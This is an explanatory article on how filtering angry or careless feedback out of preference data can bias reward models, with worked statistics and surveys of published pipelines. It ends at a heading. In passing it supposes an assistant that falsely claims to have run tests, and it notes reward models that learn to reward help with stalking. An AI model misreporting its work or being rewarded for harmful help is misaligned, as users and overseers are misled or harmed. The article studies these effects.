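# Selection effects of filtering hostile and low-effort feedback out of preference data

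## What feedback do AI developers collect, and what do they throw away?

Preference data are records of which AI answers people liked or disliked. Companies that build chat assistants use these records to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, and then use the scores to train the assistant. Before training, developers usually remove some of the feedback with a filter, which can be a rule, a classifier or a human check. Some filters target hostile feedback, which contains insults, swearing or anger, and others target low-effort feedback, such as very fast, uniform or random ratings.

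Removing records can produce a selection effect, a difference between the retained data and the full data caused by how the records were selected. If angry users complain about different failures than calm users do, or belong to different groups, a reward model trained only on calm users' feedback may score answers differently from one trained on everyone's. The size of that difference depends on what developers collect, what they discard and when they discard it.

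### From one complaint to a changed assistant

Developers rely on recorded judgements because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer. As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people also find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

Suppose a user asks an assistant for code that sorts invoices by date. The code treats the dates as text, so 10 October comes before 2 October. The user replies that the assistant is a useless piece of junk and correctly points out that it sorted the dates as text.

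To learn from the user's follow-up, a developer needs a pair of answers, one better than the other. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) get such a pair by prompting a language model to revise the original answer in light of the follow-up. They record the revision as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. In the invoice example, the revision would convert the text to real dates before sorting.

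The pair can then train a reward model. A common recipe is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, apply to Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Write x for the conversation so far, y₊ for the preferred answer, y₋ for the rejected one and r for the score. The predicted probability that a person prefers y₊ is

σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

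Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of this probability, across all pairs. Two equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Training on the invoice pair raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, and the scores of similar answers to similar requests tend to shift in the same way.

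In the last step, developers change the assistant itself. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI first trained the model on answers that people had written, then trained a reward model on human rankings, and finally used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers skip the separate reward model. Jin and colleagues mostly train the assistant directly on the pairs, using direct preference optimisation. In both designs, the complaint adds one term to a long sum in the training objective, and filtering it out removes that term.

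### Comparisons, ratings and implicit feedback

In a comparison, a person picks from or ranks two or more answers to the same request. Professional annotators produce most of these data for the popular models, though OpenAI has also asked ordinary ChatGPT users to choose between two answers. Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer one answer, and some early projects used an eight-point scale for this. Lambert notes that developers still reduce these ratings to a choice of one answer over the other before they train the reward model.

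Users can rate a single answer with a thumbs up or down, a star score or an emoji, but members of the public rarely do. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Users attached it to about 0.1% of messages. Every other message counted as a zero, so the data did not distinguish a furious user from a contented one who clicked nothing.

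Implicit feedback is a judgement that a developer infers from behaviour or from a follow-up message, such as copying an answer or correcting it. The invoice complaint belongs here, since the user filled in no form. Jin and colleagues measured how common such messages are in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. They had the model GPT-4o sort every user message by type:

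| Type of user message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request of a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Second attempt at the same request, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Second attempt, with no new information | 4.77% |
| Praise or satisfaction | 1.25% |

Second attempts with feedback outnumber praise by about 21 to 1. Not all of them are complaints. One user asked for 20 more summer-camp themes and added "make them creative". But most corrections fall in this category, and they become more common later in a conversation, making up 83% of what users write after the fifth turn.

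A developer can lose feedback by choosing which of these signals to use. Nie and colleagues built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a heart, give a thumbs up, give a thumbs down, or write a comment. To help select answers for further training, they used only continuation and the thumbs up, which performed most reliably. They did not use a user's thumbs down or written complaint as a signal, though dislike could still enter through trained annotators' comparisons, which supplied the main reward.

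The kind of feedback also limits what developers can filter. They can remove careless clicks by looking for ones that are too fast or too uniform, but a click has no tone, so a filter for hostility has to use written comments, follow-up messages, or the conversation around the click.

### Rude, wrong, careless or dangerous

Developers have several reasons to distrust a piece of feedback, and a single filter often removes feedback for more than one of them, so it helps to distinguish four properties.

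The invoice complaint is hostile in tone, but it is also an accurate bug report that names the cause of the fault.

A false judgement is a complaint or compliment that misjudges the assistant's answer. It can be polite, as when a user thanks the assistant and asks it to correct the boiling point of water at sea level to 90°C. *WildReward* (2026), a study of follow-up messages in real conversations, includes a less innocent kind, in which a user gives negative feedback after a model rightly refuses a sensitive request. A troll is a user who deliberately gives false or harmful feedback, so an angry but sincere user is not a troll.

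Feedback is low-effort when the person giving it paid little attention to the answers. An annotator who clicks the left-hand answer 200 times in a row, spending two seconds on each, has not read them, although about half of the clicks will be correct by chance if the better answer appears equally often on each side. The length of a message is a poor measure of effort, since someone who read the whole answer may write only "Wrong year."

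Whether a request is harmful depends on what the user wants done, so a filter for tone can miss it. For example, a user might ask how to read an ex-partner's private messages, receive working instructions and reply with warm thanks. The filter would keep this courteous, sincere feedback, and a reward model trained on it would give higher scores to help with stalking.

Toxicity classifiers, the usual tool for this filtering, tend not to distinguish these properties because they score the text and not the judgement behind it. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) includes a user who asked the model to detect abusive messages and pasted in some abuse for it to assess. A filter could delete this message for its toxic language, even though the abuse was only material for the task and the user neither insulted the assistant nor made a dangerous request.

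### Where feedback drops out

The earliest loss happens before anybody gives feedback, when developers choose their annotators. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues tested contractors from the hiring site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates ranked answers by quality and flagged sensitive text, defined as anything that could elicit strong negative feelings, whether toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political. The researchers compared both sets of responses with their own and applied soft cutoffs at 75% agreement. They reasonably wanted people who could handle sensitive material, but the ranking test also selected for people who shared their taste. This kind of loss leaves no discarded ratings to inspect later. Contractors also supplied the rankings used to train the reward model, even though most of the requests came from users, so a user's own irritation could not directly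 affect it.

Moderation of whole conversations comes next. Nie and colleagues run safety and privacy checks on user traffic as the first step of sampling, before annotators see any of it. The public WildChat collection shows how much moderation can remove. On the page for *WildChat 4.8M Full*, its maintainers recommend a "non-toxic" version for most purposes. They make it by removing every conversation in which OpenAI's moderation tool or Detoxify flags a message from the user or ChatGPT. According to the *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M*, 3,199,860 of 4,743,336 conversations remain, or 67%. The removed third includes requests for sexual or violent text as well as abuse of the assistant, so it doesn't measure how much hostile feedback is lost. But because the filter removes whole conversations, the recommended version also lacks any answer that provoked a flagged reply.

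Volunteers moderated OpenAssistant, a crowd-sourced project from 2023 that collected 161,443 messages from more than 13,500 people. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, set out its rules unusually fully:

- When several users flagged a message as spam, a label that covered obvious trolling, the system removed it automatically.
- Messages with labels such as hate speech, sexual content or "inappropriate" went to human moderators.
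- When reviewers marked an opening request as spam or unsuitable, the whole tree of conversation that would have grown from it ended there.

Volunteers scored messages for rudeness on a scale, and the project stored the scores for later use instead of deleting messages for being rude. The project also published the messages it had filtered out as spam, so outsiders can check what it removed.

Filters can also target users rather than single messages. OpenAssistant's moderators had a "Trollboard" that ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes on their contributions, and they could delete every message a user had written. Deleting everything is efficient when the user is a troll, but it can remove good messages along with bad ones. The ranking also puts contributors under suspicion when they are merely unpopular.

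The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American AI company Reflection, describes a rule that discards individual ratings when annotators disagree. Five annotators judge each pair of answers, and the final label is the mean of the three ratings that agree most. If the five ratings are 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1, on a scale where 3 is a tie, the mean of all five is 3.2, close to a tie. The three closest ratings (5, 4 and 4) average 4.3, a clear preference, and the label leaves out the other two. The two annotators who disagreed may have been careless, or they may have noticed something the others missed.

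Nie and colleagues tested a stricter version of the idea on judgements of how engaging an answer is. They trained one reward model only on pairs where all three annotators agreed, and another on one randomly chosen annotator's label per pair. On a test set of unanimous pairs, the first model reached 70.9% accuracy and the second 71.0%. Dropping the disputed pairs did not improve accuracy on this test, although the researchers caution that factual tasks may need more agreement.

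Companies that pay for annotation buy comparisons in weekly batches, and Lambert writes that they should expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality.

### The rules in one published pipeline

An existing reward model can also serve as the filter, which means that yesterday's scores decide which complaints can shape tomorrow's. The clearest published case is the pipeline of Jin and colleagues, who list rules for conversations and users as well as for pairs of answers:

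| Applied to | What the pipeline keeps |
|---|---|
| Conversations | English prompts only |
| Conversations | No boilerplate instructions for the image generator Midjourney |
| Conversations | Ten turns or fewer |
| Users | At least three conversations |
| Users | No more than 100 conversations |
| Users | People whom a language model judges to give meaningful feedback |
| Pairs | Revised answer scores no lower than the original |
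| Pairs | Rejected answer has a length of at least 1,878 |
| Pairs | Rejected answer scores at least −1 |
| Pairs | Gap between the two scores is at most 1 |

None of the listed rules concerns toxicity or tone, and each has a plausible purpose. Three conversations give enough text to infer a user's tastes, and accounts with more than 100 often belong to automated programs. The researchers take a short rejected answer or a wide gap in scores as a sign that the request was unclear. They discard revisions that score below the original to avoid "harmful follow-ups".

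The rules can still remove sincere complaints, including angry ones. A person who tries the assistant once, gets a bad answer, swears at it and leaves is excluded for having fewer than three conversations. The ten-turn limit removes long conversations, and corrections are most frequent in the late turns of a conversation.

The pair rules screen the invoice complaint more strictly than a swearing filter would need to. The faulty code is probably too short to pass the length rule. The pair also fails if the existing reward model gives the code a very low score, fails to detect the bug and scores the revision lower, or scores the revision more than one point higher. The remaining pairs have score gaps between zero and one. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of one corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the revision, so the pipeline favours corrections that the existing model already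 rates as modest improvements to a tolerable answer.

A toxicity filter may also have removed some conversations earlier. WildChat circulates in versions with and without flagged conversations, and Jin and colleagues do not say whether theirs had been filtered. They print the prompts for sorting messages and revising answers, but not the one for deciding whose feedback is meaningful. If a language model made that decision, it might well have marked down messages that were mostly swearing, but nobody outside the project can tell whether it did.

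Some developers filter very little. Han and colleagues' heart-emoji reward model gave low scores to some proper refusals, since users rarely send hearts to an assistant that refuses their requests. The team tried removing adversarial examples with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. They decided against major filtering, kept the adversarial examples, and relied on a separate safety reward model to discourage unsafe responses.

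### Swearing as a measurement

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, logs a user's prompt as negative when it matches a list of text patterns for hostile or frustrated language. Developers found the list after Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of the program's source code on 31 March 2026. The patterns match profanity, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating" and "this sucks", as Béchard reported in Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*.

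The developer Rahat Chowdhury wrote that the match only sends an entry to Anthropic's analytics and doesn't change the assistant's behaviour. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, then publicly confirmed that the company uses the flag as one sign of whether people are having a good experience, and plots it on a dashboard. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, told Scientific American that the measure lets the company see whether frustration rises or falls between releases. Chowdhury also found a more detailed mood classification that runs only for Anthropic staff. When an employee seems upset, the program prompts them to share the transcript, as it would for a bug report.

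Anger from staff triggers the collection of evidence, while for other users the public record shows only that anger is counted and tracked on a dashboard. It does not show whether Anthropic uses the flag to choose conversations for training, to exclude them, or for neither purpose. The leaked program runs on the user's computer, so it does not reveal what happens to the log afterwards. Anthropic did not answer Scientific American's request for comment. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, told the magazine that a signal collected for one purpose can end up being used for others that users neither expect nor agree to.

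### How little developers disclose

Most of these rules come from research papers and one volunteer project, and commercial developers publish much less. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process and, as of 2026, knows of no open model released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Recent company reports give some useful details but are vague about what they filter out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the WildChat prompts that Reflection's team used to start its synthetic conversations as "heavily filtered", but does not give the full rules. Nie and colleagues describe their safety filtering as strict but do not say how much user traffic it removes.

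None of these sources describes a rule that deletes a judgement just because the person was angry. The closest practices are OpenAssistant's review of hate speech and the general toxicity classifiers, which can catch angry feedback along with much else. Developers may rarely filter by tone, or they may do it routinely without reporting it. Outsiders cannot tell which unless developers publish the share of hostile and of civil feedback they keep.

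## How can removing feedback change what a reward model learns?

Someone who knew what share of each kind of feedback survives a developer's filter (the keep rates) could calculate how the filter changes the scores. The total amount removed doesn't predict this change well, because a filter can delete half of all feedback without changing the ranking of answers, or delete a small share and reverse the ranking.

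### Keep rates and log-odds

Take ratings of one type of answer, each either satisfied or dissatisfied, and let p be the true share of satisfied ratings. The filter keeps satisfied ratings at rate k₁ and dissatisfied ones at rate k₀. Out of N ratings, N·p·k₁ satisfied and N·(1 − p)·k₀ dissatisfied ones remain. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds of satisfaction in the retained data:

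retained odds = p / (1 − p) × k₁ / k₀

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

retained log-odds = true log-odds + log(k₁ / k₀)

If the filter keeps both kinds of feedback at the same rate, the added term is log 1 = 0. If it keeps complaints at a lower rate, the term is positive and the answers look better than they were. Log-odds matter here because a reward model's scores are on this scale, and the function σ converts them into probabilities.

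Suppose an assistant gives two types of answer. Type E enrages people when it fails, perhaps by claiming to have run tests it never ran, while type M only disappoints them, perhaps by being too long. The numbers below are invented. Each type has 1,000 ratings, and the filter drops 5% of the satisfied ratings for both. It drops 70% of the dissatisfied ratings for E but only 10% for M.

| | Type E | Type M |
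|---|---|---|
| Satisfied ratings before filtering | 600 | 700 |
| Dissatisfied ratings before filtering | 400 | 300 |
| Satisfied ratings kept | 570 | 665 |
| Dissatisfied ratings kept | 120 | 270 |
| True share satisfied | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Share satisfied in the retained data | 82.6% | 71.1% |

People prefer M, but the retained data favour E by more than eleven points. On the log-odds scale, the filter adds log(0.95/0.30) = 1.15 to E and log(0.95/0.90) = 0.05 to M. With everything else unchanged, E overtakes M once the filter drops more than about 42% of E's complaints, well below the 70% it drops here.

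A reward model learns which features of an answer are associated with satisfaction and uses them to score answers nobody has rated. If a single feature marked an answer as type E, its correct weight would be −0.44, the difference between the two true log-odds. A model trained on the retained data would learn a weight of +0.66, so it would also give higher scores to new answers that resemble E.

### The same shift in pairwise comparisons

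The shift also applies to comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer i a score uᵢ and predicts that i beats j with probability σ(uᵢ − uⱼ). This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it.

Suppose that people explain their choices in writing, and that they get angry about the answer they reject. The filter then keeps a comparison at a rate that depends on which answer lost. Call this rate cⱼ when the loser is j. Judgements that favour i over j survive at rate cⱼ, and judgements that favour j over i survive at rate cᵢ. The retained log-odds that i beats j are

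uᵢ − uⱼ + log(cⱼ / cᵢ) = (uᵢ + log(1/cᵢ)) − (uⱼ + log(1/cⱼ))

The filter effectively adds log(1/c) to each answer's score, where c is the fraction of the answer's defeats that survive, so an answer gains more when the filter deletes a larger share of its defeats. Suppose 600 of 1,000 comparisons between E and M favour M, and the filter keeps 30% of E's defeats and 90% of M's. The developer is left with 180 judgements for M and 360 for E, so a true 60% preference for M becomes a 33% preference. E's score rises by 1.20 and M's by 0.11, a difference of log 3, or 1.10. The two shifts in the ratings example differ by the same amount.

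The right-hand side of the formula is a Bradley–Terry model with altered scores. If the model fitted the full data, it fits the retained data equally well, and a test of fit will not reveal the deletions. A test is more likely to reveal a filter whose deletion rates vary from pair to pair, because n answers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs but the model has only n − 1 free parameters to describe them. Uneven deletion can even create a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, using rock-paper-scissors as their example.

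Removing very few votes can reverse a ranking when two scores are close. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two models' answers. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top-ranked model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a model ranked below 40th. A quality filter for implausible judgements might delete such votes, and deleting them might be correct.

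This was a worst-case search, and a filter that ignores which model won would be unlikely to remove those two votes. The number of votes needed also depends on the dataset. On MT-bench, where expert annotators judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes (2.74%) to change the top-ranked model.

### When a filter leaves the ranking alone

Epidemiologists have studied the same arithmetic because hospitals and clinics do not see a random sample of the population. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, give the general rule in terms of an odds ratio, which here is the odds of satisfaction with E divided by the odds of satisfaction with M:

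retained odds ratio = true odds ratio × [k₁(E) / k₀(E)] / [k₁(M) / k₀(M)]

The true odds ratio in the example is 0.64, which is below 1 because people prefer M. The filter multiplies this ratio by a factor of 3, so the odds ratio in the retained data is 1.93. A filter leaves the odds ratio unchanged whenever this factor is 1.

Filtering leaves the difference in log-odds of satisfaction between E and M unchanged if the keep rate depends only on the type of answer or only on the verdict. A developer who discards half of all E ratings, satisfied and dissatisfied alike, has fewer E ratings but the same share of satisfied ones. If the filter instead drops 70% of dissatisfied ratings for both types, the satisfied share is 570/690 (82.6%) for E and 665/755 (88.1%) for M. The order is still correct, and the difference in log-odds is the same as before filtering.

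Both percentages are still far too high. If the developer releases only answers that satisfy at least 80% of users, both types now pass when neither should. The statistics textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves the general result for logistic regression, which includes the Bradley–Terry model. Selection on the outcome alone shifts the intercept, which sets the overall level, by log(k₁/k₀) and leaves the feature weights unchanged. Nobody can recover the true intercept from the retained data without knowing the keep rates, k₁ and k₀. The textbook also credits Kagan with showing in 2001 that only the logistic curve has this property. With any other curve in place of σ, even this uniform filter could distort the weights.

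A uniform filter distorts comparisons less than ratings. If the filter keeps the same fraction c of every answer's losses, every score rises by log(1/c) and the predicted choices don't change. But uneven filtering can push pairs across a cutoff. Jin and colleagues, for instance, keep only pairs whose scores differ by at most 1, and the distortion between E and M is larger than that entire range.

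A developer can sometimes work out the direction of the error without knowing the exact rates. Jiang and Ding consider two factors that each make a record less likely to survive. If the two together reduce the chance of survival by at least the sum of their separate reductions, the retained data understate the association between them, or even reverse its sign. Dissatisfaction and type E meet this condition. The odds of dissatisfaction are 1.56 times as high for E as for M in the full data, but 0.52 times as high in the retained data.

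### How large is the bias?

Survey statisticians have a simple identity for the error that comes from losing part of a sample. Bose, of the US National Center for Education Statistics, gives it for people who do not answer a survey. Applied to a filter, it reads:

bias = (share dropped) × (mean of kept − mean of dropped)

The full mean is a weighted average of the kept and dropped means, so the bias equals the fraction of ratings dropped times the difference between the kept mean and the dropped mean. For type E, the filter dropped 310 of 1,000 ratings, and 30 of those 310 (9.7%) were satisfied. The kept mean is 82.6%, so the bias is 0.31 × (82.6 − 9.7), or 22.6 percentage points, which matches the gap between the apparent 82.6% and the true 60%. For type M, the filter dropped only 6.5% of the ratings, and more than half of those were satisfied, so the bias is 1.1 points.

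Because shares lie between 0 and 1, the identity implies that the bias in a satisfaction rate cannot exceed the share of ratings dropped. A filter that removes 2% of an answer's ratings can move its satisfaction rate by at most two percentage points.

But the ceiling applies to each type of answer separately, and an overall figure can hide heavy losses in a rare type. If E made up 1% of all ratings and M the other 99%, the filter would drop 6.7% of the total. That is barely more than the 6.5% it drops for M alone, even though the filter would remove nearly a third of E's ratings.

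### From a bad answer to a deleted record

The invented filter doesn't need a rule that mentions E, M, or whether the user was satisfied. If the developer deletes every message that contains swearing or insults and keeps the rest, the keep rate for a group of ratings is the share of them with civil wording. The keep rates in the table would follow if 5% of satisfied users swear in delight, 10% of users disappointed by M swear, and 70% of users enraged by E swear.

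*A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data* (2023) gives a more general form of this calculation for patient records. It averages the chance that a record is selected over whatever else influences selection, which for feedback would include wording. Only the intercept is wrong if the ratio of the two keep rates is constant, but the weights are distorted too if the ratio varies with the features in the model.

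The causes run in this order:

bad answer → dissatisfaction → anger → hostile wording → removal

Through this chain, a user's verdict affects whether the filter keeps it. The chain distorts the ranking when some kinds of failure provoke more anger than others, as E does. If every kind provoked the same anger, the filter would inflate every satisfaction rate without changing the ranking.

A separate path leads to the same deletion:

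habits of speech → hostile wording → removal

Some people swear at the slightest annoyance, and others stay polite when they are furious. This path may do more than reduce the amount of feedback from blunt speakers, because it joins the first chain at hostile wording. A filter that selects on a common effect of two causes can create an association between them.

Suppose 60% of 1,000 blunt users and 60% of 1,000 mild users are satisfied, and a filter keeps all satisfied feedback, 90% of the mild users' complaints and 20% of the blunt users' complaints. This leaves feedback from 600 satisfied and 80 dissatisfied blunt users, an apparent satisfaction rate of 88%. For mild users, it leaves 600 satisfied and 360 dissatisfied, a rate of 62.5%. Blunt users now appear more satisfied than mild users, although the two groups were equally satisfied. Berkson described the same kind of illusion in hospitals,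 where, as Jiang and Ding recount, two unrelated diseases can appear associated because both affect who is admitted.

Of the 440 complaints that remain after filtering, 360 come from mild speakers. If blunt and mild speakers want different things from an assistant, the reward model will learn about failures mostly from mild speakers.

### When missing records matter

Statisticians classify missing data by what affects the chance that a record is missing, a scheme that goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). Data are missing completely at random if every record has the same chance of being lost. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out. A developer who trains on a randomly chosen tenth of all ratings likewise loses only precision.

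Data are missing at random if the chance of loss differs between groups defined by the observed data but is equal within each group. For example, a scale might fail to record weights more often on soft surfaces than on hard ones, but an analyst who knows the surface used each time can compare weights within each surface type. Likewise, a filter might drop a larger share of ratings from long conversations, regardless of the verdict. The developer can then compare answers within conversations of similar length.

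Data are missing not at random if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything observed. A scale that fails more often when weighing heavy objects produces such data. The filter in the example does too, because among ratings of type E, it is 14 times as likely to remove a dissatisfied one as a satisfied one.

A developer can use these distinctions to judge whether ordinary training methods will work. Rubin showed that analysts using likelihood methods can ignore how data went missing if the data are missing at random and the parameters governing the missingness are distinct from those they want to estimate. Reward-model training maximises a likelihood, so a developer who fits the usual loss to filtered data is relying on these conditions.

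The same deletions can fall into different classes of missing data depending on what the analyst can see. If a filter acts only on wording, and the developer has stored a label for the wording of every message, then whether a hostile message is removed doesn't depend on its verdict, and the data are missing at random given that label. The developer can then give extra weight to the hostile messages that survive so that they represent the deleted ones, which is possible if the filter keeps one in ten but not if it deletes them all.

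Outsiders are worse off because, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the preference datasets available for analysis do not reliably identify raters, and many lack detailed logs of who received which task. Without those records, they cannot group ratings by user to account for a filter that targeted users. They also cannot easily tell from the comparisons alone which class of missing data applies. The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) warns that analysts may need a very large number of observations to distinguish data missing completely at random from data missing not at random.

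### Why more data does not help

Collecting more ratings reduces random error but not the bias from filtering, because the filter applies the same keep rates to new ratings as to old ones. With 1,000 ratings of type E, the 690 that survive the filter give a satisfaction estimate of 82.6%, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points. With a million ratings, the estimate would still be 82.6%, but the margin would shrink to 0.1 points. The true figure is 60%, far outside both ranges, so the larger dataset would make the developer more confident in a wrong estimate.

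Pollsters faced this problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of vaccine uptake among Indian adults from May to September 2021 with figures from India's official vaccination portal. Both surveys overestimated uptake. The larger one had a median sample of 25,000 and an average error of 37%, even after weighting. The smaller one had a median sample of 2,700 and an average error of 14%. It was more accurate despite having about 22,000 fewer responses because its designers had chosen the sample more carefully.

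*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from the operators of one large survey that drew similar criticism, argues that no single number can summarise whether a survey suits every purpose, and that a biased survey may still be good for tracking trends. The formula supports the second claim if the keep rates stay constant from month to month, because log(k₁/k₀) is then constant too and a change in the retained log-odds is a real change.

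The share of complaints that a filter removes as hostile may change exactly when something goes wrong. Suppose a new version of an assistant lowers user satisfaction from 70% to 60%, but its failures make users so angry that the filter removes most of their complaints. Satisfaction measured from the remaining feedback then rises from 71% to 83%.

### Discarded records usually still exist

Unlike a pollster, who cannot read the answers of people who never responded, a developer who filters feedback usually still has the discarded records and can use them to calculate every term in the bias identity instead of guessing. For type E, reading a random sample of the 310 discarded ratings would soon show that about nine in ten were complaints. The developer would still have to judge how many of the complaints were sincere, since the calculations so far are based on the assumption that every rating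 is genuine.

Some feedback is never recorded. An annotator who failed a screening test produced no rankings, and a user who closed the window in disgust may have left no rating. This is ordinary nonresponse, and developers have to estimate the missing feedback with a model.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, show how much missing feedback can harm a reward model when users signal approval by copying an answer. A satisfied user may well copy a factual answer, but few people copy a reply from a casual chat, even if they liked it. The researchers simulated this by hiding many of the positive labels in three datasets with known labels, with a probability that depended on the true preference. They then tested the reward models on labels they had left intact.

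In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, a reward model that treated missing feedback as disapproval explained 15% of the variation in the UltraFeedback dataset's true labels. A model that estimated both what users preferred and how likely they were to react explained 52%. The gap was widest when only a tenth of satisfied users gave feedback, and it narrowed as more of them did. The simulation tested missing praise, not deleted complaints. Wang and colleagues also wrote the rule that determined which users gave no feedback, so real users may be harder to model.

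## Does angry feedback contain real information about failures?

Complaints make up nearly all the explicit feedback that users volunteer in conversation. *WildReward* used a language model to classify the user's next message after 10,000 answers in WildChat. About 17% of these messages were negative, 1% were positive and 82% expressed no clear judgement. A filter that removed every negative message would therefore delete about 94% of the explicit judgements.

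An earlier hand count found a similar imbalance. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback*, started with 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chats from the Chatbot Arena site and a related demo. They set aside conversations that were offensive, unsettling or not in English, which left 223. In these they found 101 pieces of feedback:

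| What the user did | Count |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for clarification | 24 |
| Pointed out an error and corrected it | 18 |
| Pointed out an error without correcting it | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the model | 9 |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran an automatic detector over the whole collection and found about 15 negative messages for each positive one. They suggest this is because a correction may get the user a better answer, while thanks will not. Their hand count may leave out some of the angriest users, since they removed offensive conversations before counting.

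Many failures draw no complaint. In 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, earlier annotators had marked 48 errors, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted only 11 pieces of feedback. A developer who deletes an accurate complaint may therefore lose the only report of a fault that several users encountered.

### How often users are hostile, and when

Open hostility is much rarer than dissatisfaction. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 1.5 million English user messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M using a list of hostile phrases and the dataset's moderation labels. After correcting for false alarms, they estimated that users mistreated the assistant in 0.90% of messages. That figure includes insults, threats, attempts to override the assistant's rules and pressure for sexual content.

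Some of these hostile messages cannot be feedback, because users send them before the assistant has answered anything. Across 24 models, the share of opening messages that the moderation tool labelled as harassment ranged from 0.20% to 7.03%. The range was narrower for messages that followed an answer, from 0.34% to 2.26%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that most of the difference between models comes from the users each one attracts.

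Insults and threats become more common as a conversation goes on. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, a list of abusive phrases matched 0.53% of second messages and 1.25% of twelfth messages. Hostility was also more common after the assistant apologised (3.16% of next messages, against 1.66% otherwise). In a sample of genuine apologies, 57% came without a fix.

One would expect this timing if repeated failures make people angry. But users who are already hostile tend to stay hostile, and accounting for that removes about half of the link between apologies and phrase-list matches. Zeng and colleagues also did not check whether the assistant had made a mistake, so they cannot say how many of the insults came with a justified complaint.

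Their checks show that common filters are poor at identifying angry feedback. An AI judge reviewed 78 messages that had matched the profanity list and found that the user was swearing at the assistant in only 9. It also reviewed 223 messages that the moderation tool had labelled as harassment but the phrase list had missed. Only 18 were aimed at the assistant, and most of the others asked it to produce toxic content.

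### What sets off a complaint

A complaint could reflect the user's conduct more than the quality of the answer. The request might have been abusive or too vague, or the assistant might have properly refused it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked at all three possibilities in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*.

They first labelled every user message after the opening one in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. More than half of these messages contained feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback in each of the LMSYS conversations, so that part of the sample overstates how common feedback is. The annotators agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

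Liu and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback on a larger scale. From both LMSYS and WildChat, they sampled 1,000 requests that led to complaints, 1,000 that led to praise and 1,000 at random, and scored them with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier. In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the other two groups, partly because some users thank a model for complying when it should have refused. Requests that led to complaints were slightly more toxic than random ones in LMSYS, but the difference was not significant in WildChat.

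These scores describe the request that came before the feedback. Liu and colleagues did not score the tone of the feedback, so their result cannot show whether angry complaints are less accurate than calm ones. It does suggest that removing conversations with toxic requests would discard a slightly larger share of the praise than of the complaints.

Refusals explain very few complaints. They made up about 2.5% of the sampled answers in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and the rate hardly differed between answers that drew complaints, praise or neither. *WildReward* also used an AI check to look for users who had complained about a justified refusal, and found about 572 cases while building a dataset of 186,000 labelled answers.

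Vague requests may explain somewhat more of the complaints, at least among people who are testing models. Liu and colleagues rated requests on seven criteria, such as specificity. In LMSYS, requests that led to complaints averaged 0.231, against 0.311 for random ones. In WildChat, which is closer to everyday use, the averages were almost the same (0.317 and 0.314).

All these comparisons depend on an inaccurate detector. When Liu and colleagues tested it against their hand labels, only 30% of the messages it marked as negative were actually negative, and only 26% of those it marked as positive were actually positive. Having so many mislabeled messages in each group would tend to hide real differences between complaints and praise.

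### Can a model use a complaint to repair its answer?

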